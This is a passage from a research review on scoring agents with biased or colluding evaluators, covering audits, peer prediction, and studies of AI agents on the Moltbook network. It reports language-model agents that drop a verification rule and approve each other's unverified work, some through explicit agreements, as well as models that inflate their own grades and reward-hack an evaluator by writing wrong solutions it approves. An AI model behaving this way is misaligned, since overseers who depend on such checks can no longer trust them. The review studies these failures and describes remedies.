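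If the constants are 1, the agent makes about 300 other choices in its first 10,000, or 3%, and about 3,700 in its first million, or 0.4%. Its loss per choice gets closer to Δ as it learns what its evaluators like. A bias that raised every score equally would do no harm, since the best action would still score highest.

Ghasemi and Crowley illustrate the problem with a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the goal is worth 20, stepping into lava is worth −50, and any other step is worth −0.1. One ordinary square contains "candy", which adds nothing to its value. Eight of the ten evaluators score the candy square +10, and the other two score it −0.1, its true value. The mean is (8 × 10 − 2 × 0.1) / 10, or 7.98. If the agent can return to the square, three visits bring a higher total score than reaching the goal.

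### Why consensus fails

A common defence against bad ratings is to use the median, which a few extreme scores barely affect. The table shows the candy square's score for different numbers of biased evaluators.

| Biased evaluators out of ten | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.92 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 3.94 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 6 | 5.96 | 10 |
| 8 | 7.98 | 10 |

The median is exactly right while the biased evaluators are a minority, but completely wrong once they are a majority. The eight biased evaluators also score lava at −1, so its mean is −10.8 and its median is −1, and the median understates the danger more than the mean does.

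Other methods estimate how reliable each evaluator is. The best known, Dawid-Skene, starts from the most common answer, gives more weight to evaluators who agree with it, and repeats the process with the new weights. On the candy square, it would start from +10, rate the two honest evaluators as unreliable, and then assign +10 a higher probability.

No formula for combining ratings can correct for a biased majority in general. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that when fewer than half of raters are reliable, a dishonest group can copy the honest group's pattern of ratings and apply it to different items. The two groups then look equally consistent, so the ratings don't show which one is honest.

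Consensus can also fail without dishonesty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a panel of model judges provides:

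equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the panel is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. More accurate judges weren't more independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one test, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

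Voting can still work well when the voters make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among different models picked out correct answers better than the trained checkers it tested, and attributes this to differences in the models' errors.

### Auditing the evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley's remedy is to compare evaluators with an independent check instead of with each other. The check might be a safety rule or a known fact. It is too limited to teach the agent its whole task, but it can show which evaluators to trust. After each audit, the agent updates every evaluator's weight:

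new weight = old weight × e^(−η × error)

The error is the distance between the evaluator's score and the check, and η is a learning rate. The agent then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average of the scores.

Suppose the agent steps into lava and the check returns −50. The two honest evaluators agree, so their error is 0. The eight biased evaluators give −1, so their error is 49. If η is 0.1, each biased evaluator's weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−4.9), or about 0.0074. Their combined weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.006, while the honest evaluators keep 0.2. After rescaling, the biased group has about 3% of the total weight.

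This audit also lowers the weighted average for the candy square, which the check doesn't cover, from 7.98 to about 0.19. A second audit brings it close to the true −0.1. Biased evaluators lose influence more slowly when their errors are smaller. If they were off by only 1, reducing their share to 1% would take about 60 audits.

### Three simulated tests

In the grid, agents that learned from the mean or the median went for the candy, while the audited agent learned to avoid the lava and reach the goal. The second test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to move forward. Eight of the ten evaluators penalised movement, so an ordinary agent learned to stand still. The audited agent learned to hop about as well as one trained on the true reward.

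The third test was a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and learns only from the scores. Ghasemi and Crowley varied the share of biased evaluators and compared the audited agent with Dawid-Skene.

| Biased evaluators | Dawid-Skene | Audited agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Does well | Does almost as well |
| 20% | Does well | Does well |
| 40% | Sometimes chooses worse options | Loses almost nothing |
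| 60% and 80% | Keeps losing at a constant rate | Loses less and less over time |
| 100% | Fails | Fails |

Ghasemi and Crowley report that when every evaluator was biased, the audited agent stopped trusting all of them and fell back on random choices. That doesn't follow from their update rule, because the weights always add up to 1. If all ten evaluators are equally wrong, each keeps a tenth of the weight and the agent goes on learning from the biased average. To fail safely, it would need a separate rule for ignoring feedback when even the best evaluator does badly.

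The Hopper result also needs some caution. Ghasemi and Crowley describe the check as a test of whether the robot makes progress, but their list of settings gives it as the true reward itself. If the list is right, the agent's auditing system received the reward it was supposed to recover on about one step in ten. All three environments are simulations, and people wrote the checks by hand, which Ghasemi and Crowley consider the main limitation of their method.

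### Evaluators who are honest only when checked

In another bandit test, biased evaluators could adjust their scores to regain influence, and their bias fell almost to zero. Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that an evaluator who maintains a bias of more than twice the typical noise will lose influence. A smaller bias could still matter when two actions are close in value.

The proof assumes that the check is an unbiased estimate of true value. The grid's check is accurate about lava but gives no information about candy. The audit worked there because the designers gave the same eight evaluators biases about both lava and candy. If those evaluators had scored lava correctly at −50 and only exaggerated the value of candy, they would have passed every audit, and the candy square would have kept its score of 7.98.

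Audits could make the problem worse. If the two honest evaluators were each off by 1 about the lava while the biased ones were exactly right, 30 audits at the same learning rate would cut the honest evaluators' combined weight from 20% to about 1%. The candy square's score would then rise to about 9.9.

This could easily happen with real evaluators. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of paid online work, warns that dishonest workers may recognise test questions and answer only those properly. The mismatch can also be unintentional, since a person may judge arithmetic accurately and still prefer a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel.

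A better audit covers a random sample of everything the evaluators score. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, raters submit their ratings first, and the manager then rates a few randomly chosen items. An algorithm looks for large groups of raters who agree with each other. If at least 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the manager uses the ratings of the sampled items to decide which one to trust. The manager doesn't have to rate more items as the total grows. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) applies the same idea to data in general, using a small verified sample to choose from a short list of possible answers.

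Random audits would catch the candy bias only if the manager can tell what candy is worth. They are less useful for questions that nobody can judge independently.

### Paying raters to predict one another

Peer prediction tries to reward honesty without any independent check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, first describe the problem with paying raters to agree. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of customers and a bad one pleases 45%. A customer who had a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next customer will be pleased. If she is paid for matching the next customer's report, she does best to report a good experience.

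Miller and colleagues instead use her report to predict what another rater will say, then score the prediction:

score = ln(predicted probability of what the other rater said)

If she honestly reports a bad experience, the system predicts a 54% chance that the other rater will be pleased. If she falsely reports a good one, it predicts 71%. Since the true chance is 54%, honesty gives her an expected score of −0.69 and lying gives her −0.75. So she does best by telling the truth, provided the other rater does too.

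But if everyone else always reports a good experience, a rater who does the same scores ln(0.71), or about −0.34, while one who reports a bad experience scores about −0.62, so nobody gains by being honest alone. In this example, each rater also scores higher than in a fully honest group, where the average is about −0.63. Such a group is colluding, and its reports contain no information about the product.

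Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that these uninformative equilibria, in which no rater gains by changing strategy alone, are unavoidable. Some later schemes make constant answers less rewarding by comparing reports across many items, but raters can get around this by all basing their reports on something easy to see. Students grading essays, for example, could all grade by length. Their grades would vary from essay to essay and match each other well, so a scheme that uses only the grades can't distinguish them from careful judgments. Some experiments with people have found honest reporting, and at least one has found collusion.

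Gao and colleagues suggest having a trusted grader check a random share of the work, and paying a fixed reward for the rest. Careful grading is worthwhile if:

chance of a check × extra reward for care when checked ≥ cost of care

If grading carefully takes 1 unit of effort and earns 5 more units of reward when the work is checked, checking 20% of the work is enough to make up for the effort, whatever the other students do. Adding peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed in any of the schemes examined, and may increase it, because the checks must then also make up for what a student would lose by disagreeing with a group that grades by length. A version of the simpler system, without peer prediction, worked well over three years in a large class.

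*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a related method that gives people with minority views a reason to report them. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted score highly. If 30% of people dislike a product but the group expected only 20% to, saying you dislike it can earn a high score even though most people disagree.

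None of these incentives corrects a sincere mistake. If eight evaluators believe that candy is valuable, rewarding them for honesty will only encourage them to say so.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's score as a training reward. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different form of peer prediction. They score a model's answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, predict another model's answer:

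score = ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

If seeing the answer doubles the probability the expert gives to the other answer, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it halves that probability, the score is about −0.69.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert is useful because it can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on information from the other model. Misleading information therefore does more damage to its predictions and gets a lower score.

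A deceptive majority can still defeat the method. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when half the models were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues' guarantees cover a model that deceives alone, not a group that colludes. The scores also correlated with accuracy much more strongly in mathematics (0.80) than in the humanities (0.02), so they may be of little help with the questions that are hardest to check.

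Scores based on shared information seem harder to game than a model's direct judgment. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), one such score distinguished faithful answers from manipulated ones with a measure of accuracy above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for model judges. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) likewise finds that a model judge matched human ratings well but was easy to manipulate.

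Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply the idea to reviewers. Several models label another model's answers as correct or incorrect. For each pair of reviewers, the system counts how often they gave each combination of labels and calculates:

(both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (first "correct" only × second "correct" only)

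The method calculates a result for each of two separate batches of answers and multiplies the two results to get the reward. If two reviewers both say "correct" five times and "incorrect" three times, and each says "correct" once when the other says "incorrect", the result for that batch is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1, or 14. A reviewer that always says "correct" gets 0, however often the other agrees. This removes the simplest form of collusion, and Chen and colleagues report that the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods.

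A reviewer that always reverses its honest labels earns the same reward as an honest reviewer, because the reversal changes the sign of both results and leaves their product the same. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by starting from a truthful model and keeping the reviewers close to it. Their method still rewards the model that writes the answers for matching the reviewers' majority vote, so that model can learn any mistake most reviewers share. Luo and colleagues instead base reviewers' rewards on whether the reviewers had evidence for accepting the work.

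## Language-model agents that approve each other's work

Luo and colleagues developed their method for a game in which two language-model agents repeatedly check each other's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced the game in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). The game is a small model of one agent reviewing another's code or auditing its records.

### The peer-verification game

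The game lasts ten episodes. In every episode, each agent uses software tools to do its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. The program keeps a raw log of every tool call. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete, unedited log. A log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but the agents get five rounds of messages of 200 characters each, or about 1,000 characters in all. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the agent must reject under the rule.

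An agent earns 10 points if it judges its peer's work correctly and another 10 if the peer judges its own work correctly. An agent that has done its task well therefore gains 10 points when its peer accepts, which makes acceptance a form of approval reward. After each episode, the agents learn which verdicts were wrong, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory. The agents are told to earn as much as possible while complying with the rule. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the log.

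### How acceptance builds up

Luo and colleagues report that, across ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of games. They also ran the game themselves with the model Qwen3.6-27B. No agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but more than half had done so by the third and all had by the sixth. In the remaining four episodes, both agents accepted 97.5% of the time.

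The private notes show how this happened. An agent that followed the rule usually learned afterwards that its verdict was wrong, because its peer had done the task correctly. After a few such episodes, it would write that a missing log was no reason to reject automatically, and then accept. In the original study's records, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had just rejected switched to accepting 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes may not have caused all of these switches, since an agent already inclined to accept could also be more likely to write a note relaxing the rule.

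### Why breaking the rule pays

Qwen agents did about 87% of their tasks correctly, so an agent that accepts blindly is right about 87% of the time and averages 8.7 points for its verdict. An agent that follows the rule is right only when its peer has made a mistake, and averages 1.3 points. The peer receives the same points for that verdict. If both agents accept blindly, each averages 17.4 points per episode, compared with 2.6 if both follow the rule.

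Each acceptance benefits both agents on average, so they don't face a social dilemma. The harm falls on anyone who relies on the check, because about one in eight approved pieces of work is faulty.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Unlike colleagues who overlook each other's idleness, the agents don't need to like each other, because an agent averages 8.7 points for accepting even if its peer rejects its work in return. The pull toward accepting comes from feedback on outcomes, which is accurate but conflicts with the rule. The scoring treats every rejection as a claim that the work is wrong, though an agent may reject work only because the log didn't arrive. A third verdict, "not verified", would remove much of this conflict, but the game doesn't offer one.

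### A penalty that has to keep growing

An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work loses a further λ. If the peer's work is right with probability p, the average rewards are:

accepting without the log: p − (1 − p) × (1 + λ)

rejecting without the log: (1 − p) − p

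The two are equal when:

λ = (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

When p is 0.87, λ is 1.48 / 0.13, or about 11. In the game, where a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing, the equivalent penalty is about 57 points. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of competence.

| Peer's work is right | Average for accepting blindly | Average for rejecting | λ needed | Same penalty in game points |
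|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 5 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 11 | 57 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 | 180 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 | 980 |

As agents become more competent, accepting work without checking it earns a reward more often and a penalty less often. When 99% of the work is good, the penalty for accepting one bad piece has to cancel the rewards for accepting 99 good ones. To set the penalty, a developer would also need to know this percentage, p, which varies between tasks and changes during training. If penalties are that large and rare, a few unlucky episodes can dominate what the agents learn.

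Competence doesn't explain much of the difference between models, though. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues set aside for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 91.5%, and colluded in 82% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded in 85% with a success rate of 83.5%, but Gemma 4 31B colluded in only 14% with a success rate of 86%. All three could have earned far more by accepting blindly, so models evidently differ in how easily feedback leads them to abandon a rule.

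### When the incentive changes

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether collusion stops once it no longer benefits the agents. The experiment used a version of the game with code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then resumed from it under different conditions, with 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting each other's work without the log.

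| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, explained | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received any reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to maintain it.

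The penalty in this experiment applied to every acceptance without the log, including acceptances of good work. An agent could then earn no more than 0 for accepting and no less than 0 for rejecting, so following the rule was the better choice however competent the peer was. Most pairs still kept accepting throughout the four test episodes. They may have needed longer to learn from the penalty, but at that point their behaviour reflected what they had learned earlier more than the current rewards.

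Nine of the 45 pairs began colluding with an explicit agreement. In one of these pairs, a Gemini agent proposed that both accept if their conclusions seemed reasonable. The other 36 pairs colluded without such an agreement.

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory of the game. After the reward ended, the newcomer never accepted without the log, although its experienced partner did so in 56% to 99% of verdicts, depending on the model. So conversation alone didn't change what the newcomer approved of. When the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept and collusion often returned, even between different models.

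The most reliable remedy was making the rule possible to follow. Once agents learned they could send complete logs, those that had been colluding accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

### Rewarding evidence

Developers can't always remove the obstacle that makes a rule hard to follow. In PROVE, a method published in November 2026, Luo and colleagues leave the game unchanged and train the agents with a separate reward. A program first checks whether the complete log reached the reviewer.

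| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log didn't arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always worth 1 more than accepting. This difference doesn't depend on the probability p, so there's no penalty to adjust as agents improve. Rejecting everything isn't the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it. Half the training games allowed messages long enough to carry the log, so agents could practise with and without it. During training they still saw the ordinary points and feedback.

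A game involves hundreds of calls to the model, only a few of which are verdicts. PROVE gives each call credit for the outcome it affects:

- A verdict receives the reward in the table.
- A message receives the average reward for both agents' verdicts, because it affects what both of them can check.
- A private note receives the reward for the agent's next verdict.
- A call spent on the agent's own task receives +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

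Agents play the same sequence of tasks four times, and the method compares each call with the corresponding call in the other games. Suppose an agent accepts without the log in the third episode of one game and rejects in the other three. The four rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.25. The acceptance is 0.75 below average, so training makes it less likely, while the rejections are 0.25 above average and become more likely. If each game received a single score instead, a game with one unsupported acceptance would score higher than games with two, and training would reinforce that acceptance along with everything else in the game.

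### What the training changed

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. The first two rows of the table cover games in which the log couldn't be sent. The other rows also include games in which it could.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
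| Individual verdicts accepting without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks done correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Work accepted when the complete log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Faulty work rejected | 25.0% | 70.4% |

The 1.0% is one episode out of 100. Just before it, one agent had written that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode.

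The trained agents followed the rule even though they learned more than three times as often that a rejection had been wrong. After such feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training. When they wrote one, they accepted work without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

Agents that weren't credited for their own tasks during training got worse at them. After four rounds, they did 80.8% of their tasks correctly, compared with 85.8% for the untrained model and 86.7% for the full method. The same model does the work and reviews it, so training it only on reviewing can make its work worse.

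The results also held when only one agent in a pair was trained. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its untrained peer did so in 69%. In separate tests, Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit. Under these conditions, untrained pairs colluded in 40% to 52% of episodes, and trained pairs in less than 2%.

Most of the improvement in catching faulty work came from games in which agents had to reject everything, so it is less impressive than it looks. In games where the log could be sent, the published figures imply that trained agents accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work, compared with 18 of 26 before training. The agents had mainly learned to insist on evidence, and had improved less at judging it.

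PROVE also needs a rule that a program can check without relying on the agents, for example by confirming that a log arrived or that code passed its tests, so it doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess. Luo and colleagues tested it in one kind of game, with two agents at a time, and don't know how well training on one rule carries over to a very different one.

### Training on peers' scores

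For many tasks, no log or test can show whether an answer is good. Researchers have tried using other models' scores as the reward instead, and whether this works depends largely on how the scoring models are rewarded.

*Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes three models that got better at answering questions about images by training on their own ratings. Each model wrote 15 answers to every question, and all three rated the answers without being told which model had written each one. The researchers then trained each model to prefer the highest-rated answer to the lowest-rated. Over three rounds, the models' average score on 15 tests rose from about 48% to 57%, although the gains had nearly levelled off by the end. One of the models reached 57% this way, compared with 54% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers to the same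 questions.

The scorers received no reward for the scores they gave. Training used only questions on which the best answer scored far above the worst, so a panel that rated everything highly would have produced no training data. Leaving out the models' scores for their own answers made little difference, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to the blind scoring.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, show what can happen when reviewers do have a stake. In their main design, one agent proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes in it, and a third gives a score from 1 to 3 based on both. The rewards are:

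solver's reward = (score − 1) / 2

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

A critic gains by finding a real mistake. The solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so they can't both gain from a generous review. The scorer's reward doesn't depend on the score it gives. Four copies of a small model trained this way improved by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on each of seven tests when they worked alone.

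The researchers then removed the scorer. Reviewers now judged solutions directly and earned reward for agreeing with one another. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1 as the agents came to approve every solution. Their average test results fell slightly below those of the untrained model.

Mutual inflation was therefore measured, at least in this design, but it isn't evidence that models trade favours, because approving everything was an easy way for reviewers to agree. None of these training experiments tested whether a model scores a particular peer higher in return for higher scores from that peer. The agreements in Cahyono's game come closer to trading favours, but those agents exchanged verdicts on whether to accept work, and their training didn't depend on the result.

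Such training can also fail without inflating scores. When Xue and colleagues instead had agents score solutions without a critic, the scores fell over time because the judges became stricter. Test results again ended up below those of the untrained model.

A model can also inflate its reward without peers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies models whose reward is the grade they give themselves. Such a model earns the most reward by always giving itself the top grade, even when its work is imperfect, and the models in the experiments did inflate their grades.

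*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when an evaluator answers "yes" to questions about its work. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Including true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, much as a small number of audits can keep human evaluators' scores useful.

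### Judges that favour their own answers

Models may also overrate their own work when they gain nothing by it. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored every answer from 1 to 10. Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, even when the names were hidden. Some of this gap may reflect how strictly each model scored all answers, or a preference for answers written in its own style.

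On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, a model's accuracy correlated more strongly with its average score from peers (0.904) than with the score it gave itself (0.538). Peer scores were less reliable for individual answers to the models' own questions, where their correlation with one human reviewer's ratings was 0.52.

Excluding a model's rating of itself doesn't remove a general preference for machine-written text. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and its own feedback higher. If developers used such a judge to train a model, the model could get higher ratings by writing in the judge's style without being more helpful.

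Evidence from scientific peer review is harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) finds that reviewers who used a language model gave higher scores than other reviewers did, by 0.63 points for papers written with a language model but only 0.25 points for papers written without one. This gap could come from favouritism towards machine-assisted writing, or from the two groups of reviewers receiving papers of different quality.

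The models in these comparisons had no reason to score strategically. That could change if developers trained them to rank higher in a ranking based on each other's scores. A model could then improve its position by giving its rivals lower scores than they deserve, even if its rating of itself didn't count. Margalit and colleagues raise this as a future concern but didn't measure it. One remedy they suggest, drawn from research on how groups can choose winners from among their own members, is to divide the members into subgroups so that no one's ratings affect their own chances of being chosen.

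## Upvotes on a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Agents vote each other's posts and comments up or down and collect karma, a public reputation score. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a karma leaderboard on the homepage. People can read the site but aren't supposed to post.

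### Agents and their owners

A typical Moltbook agent runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer. The owner installs instructions from Moltbook, registers the agent, and confirms ownership by email and a post on X. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then regularly fetches a checklist from the site and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Since early February it has done this every 30 minutes.

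Owners can add their own instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) had its agents pick three new posts to comment on, upvote everything they "genuinely find interesting", and follow any agent they had upvoted several times. An upvote may therefore reflect an owner's instruction to vote as well as an agent's opinion of a post.

According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*, people posing as agents exploited the site's weak security to stage some of its most viral posts, including one in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a secret language. In February the site introduced puzzles meant to keep people out.

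Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). The site is still running, but a small group of accounts came to write most of its posts. In its first 40 days, it had about 120,000 authors. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, counted 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors between 19 April and 3 May, and the most active tenth of those authors wrote 78.1% of the posts.

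### Who gets the votes

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. They found that 53.9% of the posts and 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes. Only 0.9% of posts had a downvote, and posts received about 163 upvotes for every downvote. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes.

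Zerhoudi and colleagues blame the shortage of upvotes on the agents' checklist, which included commenting but not upvoting until around 1 March. Their figures give this explanation limited support. After the change, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly, from 62.5% to 60.9%. The data cover only four days under the new checklist, so a larger effect could have come later.

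Spam probably accounts for many of the ignored posts. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts from 27 January to 28 February. Automated messages for creating and trading a token called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of those posts.

A post's length has little to do with how many upvotes it gets. The correlation is 0.063, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Upvotes correlate more strongly with the number of comments (0.317), perhaps because early votes make a post more visible, which brings more votes and comments. Longer posts are much more likely to get some response, though. About 85% of posts with over 500 words received a comment or an upvote, compared with 17% of posts with ten words or fewer. Many of those responses were probably automated, since about half of the posts that drew comments got their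 first one within a minute.

Karma totals are a poor measure of approval, and votes on individual posts are safer evidence. The agent with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had 235,000 points but only four posts. Even if each post had matched the most upvoted post on the site, the four together would have received about 31,000 upvotes. Feng and colleagues list karma scores of up to 14.6 million, more than three times all the upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted. Some karma must therefore have come from something other than the votes in these datasets.

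Agents rarely return each other's comments. Only 3.3% of commenting relationships were mutual in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, and 2.9% in Feng and colleagues', compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. These figures count comments, so they don't rule out agents trading upvotes. But they show little sign of the lasting pairs that learned to exchange approval in Flache and Macy's simulated work groups.

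Estimates of the site's size vary between datasets. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.9 million posts between 28 January and 17 February, six times as many as Zerhoudi and colleagues found in twice the time. Feng and colleagues found 356,389 token posts on 9 February alone, while Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 148,897 posts of all kinds on the busiest day. The teams evidently captured different parts of the site, so figures such as the share of posts without upvotes depend partly on how much spam each team collected.

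### Do upvotes change what agents write?

Karma doesn't ordinarily change a model's weights. An upvote can influence an agent's later posts only if the agent reads or remembers it, if its instructions tell it to seek votes, or if its owner notices which posts do well and changes those instructions. Researchers disagree about how much Moltbook agents remember. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists them as having memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say they keep no lasting memory between sessions.

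Some agents seem to want karma. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) quotes a profile, written by either an agent or its owner, that reads "speedrunning Moltbook karma", meaning collecting it as fast as possible. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) analysed 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and found that karma and upvotes were among the 16 most prominent topics. The method groups posts with similar meanings, so a topic about karma could include both requests for votes and discussions of how voting works. It is unknown how common open requests for votes are.

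Li and colleagues tested whether agents move towards whatever earned them upvotes. They split each agent's posts into successive batches, for example of ten, and used a language model to turn every post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Within each batch they picked out the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. They then checked how the next batch compared:

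net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

Suppose an agent's next ten posts are 0.05 closer in meaning to its three most popular posts and 0.02 further from its three least popular. Its net progress is 0.05 + 0.02, or 0.07. A positive number suggests that the agent is learning from the votes it receives.

The results centred on zero and were almost the same when Li and colleagues shuffled the scores within each batch. Shuffling breaks any link between votes and content but leaves the agent's other changes intact. A similar test of wording instead of meaning gave the same result.

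Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 9,214 agents that each had a written persona, a profile describing the agent's character or interests. They compared what each agent posted before and after its most upvoted post. Afterwards, 71% of the agents wrote posts that matched their persona less closely, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

This is weaker evidence that votes change behaviour. Agents' average similarity to their personas was falling anyway, from 0.509 on their first day to 0.476 over their first week, so splitting their posts at almost any point might show a decline. Many agents also began by introducing themselves, and an introduction naturally resembles a profile. Feng and colleagues don't describe a comparison with shuffled votes or a randomly chosen post. An agent that moves away from its persona also isn't necessarily moving towards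 what other agents like.

They also report that popular agents post more after a success. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60% of posts came after each agent's most upvoted one, compared with about 35% among agents with less karma. If votes were random, the most upvoted post would on average come near the middle of an agent's history, and about half of its posts would follow. The extra ten percentage points among the top agents could arise simply because posts attracted more votes in the site's early days.

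Li and colleagues' test is more convincing because it has a proper baseline, but it could miss some adaptation. It includes only agents with at least two full batches of posts, and they found that the most active agents changed least. It could also miss a few karma-seekers among thousands of indifferent agents. And since so many posts get no upvotes, the best and worst posts in a batch may differ by only a vote or two, which gives agents little to learn from even if they pay attention to upvotes.

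Agents responded much more clearly to instructions. Posts per day fell by 48% when the site added an instruction to its checklist against posting just because time had passed.

### Warnings and complaints

Agents almost never downvote, but they criticise one another in writing. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from an archive of the site. About 18% of the posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run" or "must". These posts were more likely than others to draw replies warning that something was unsafe or against the rules.

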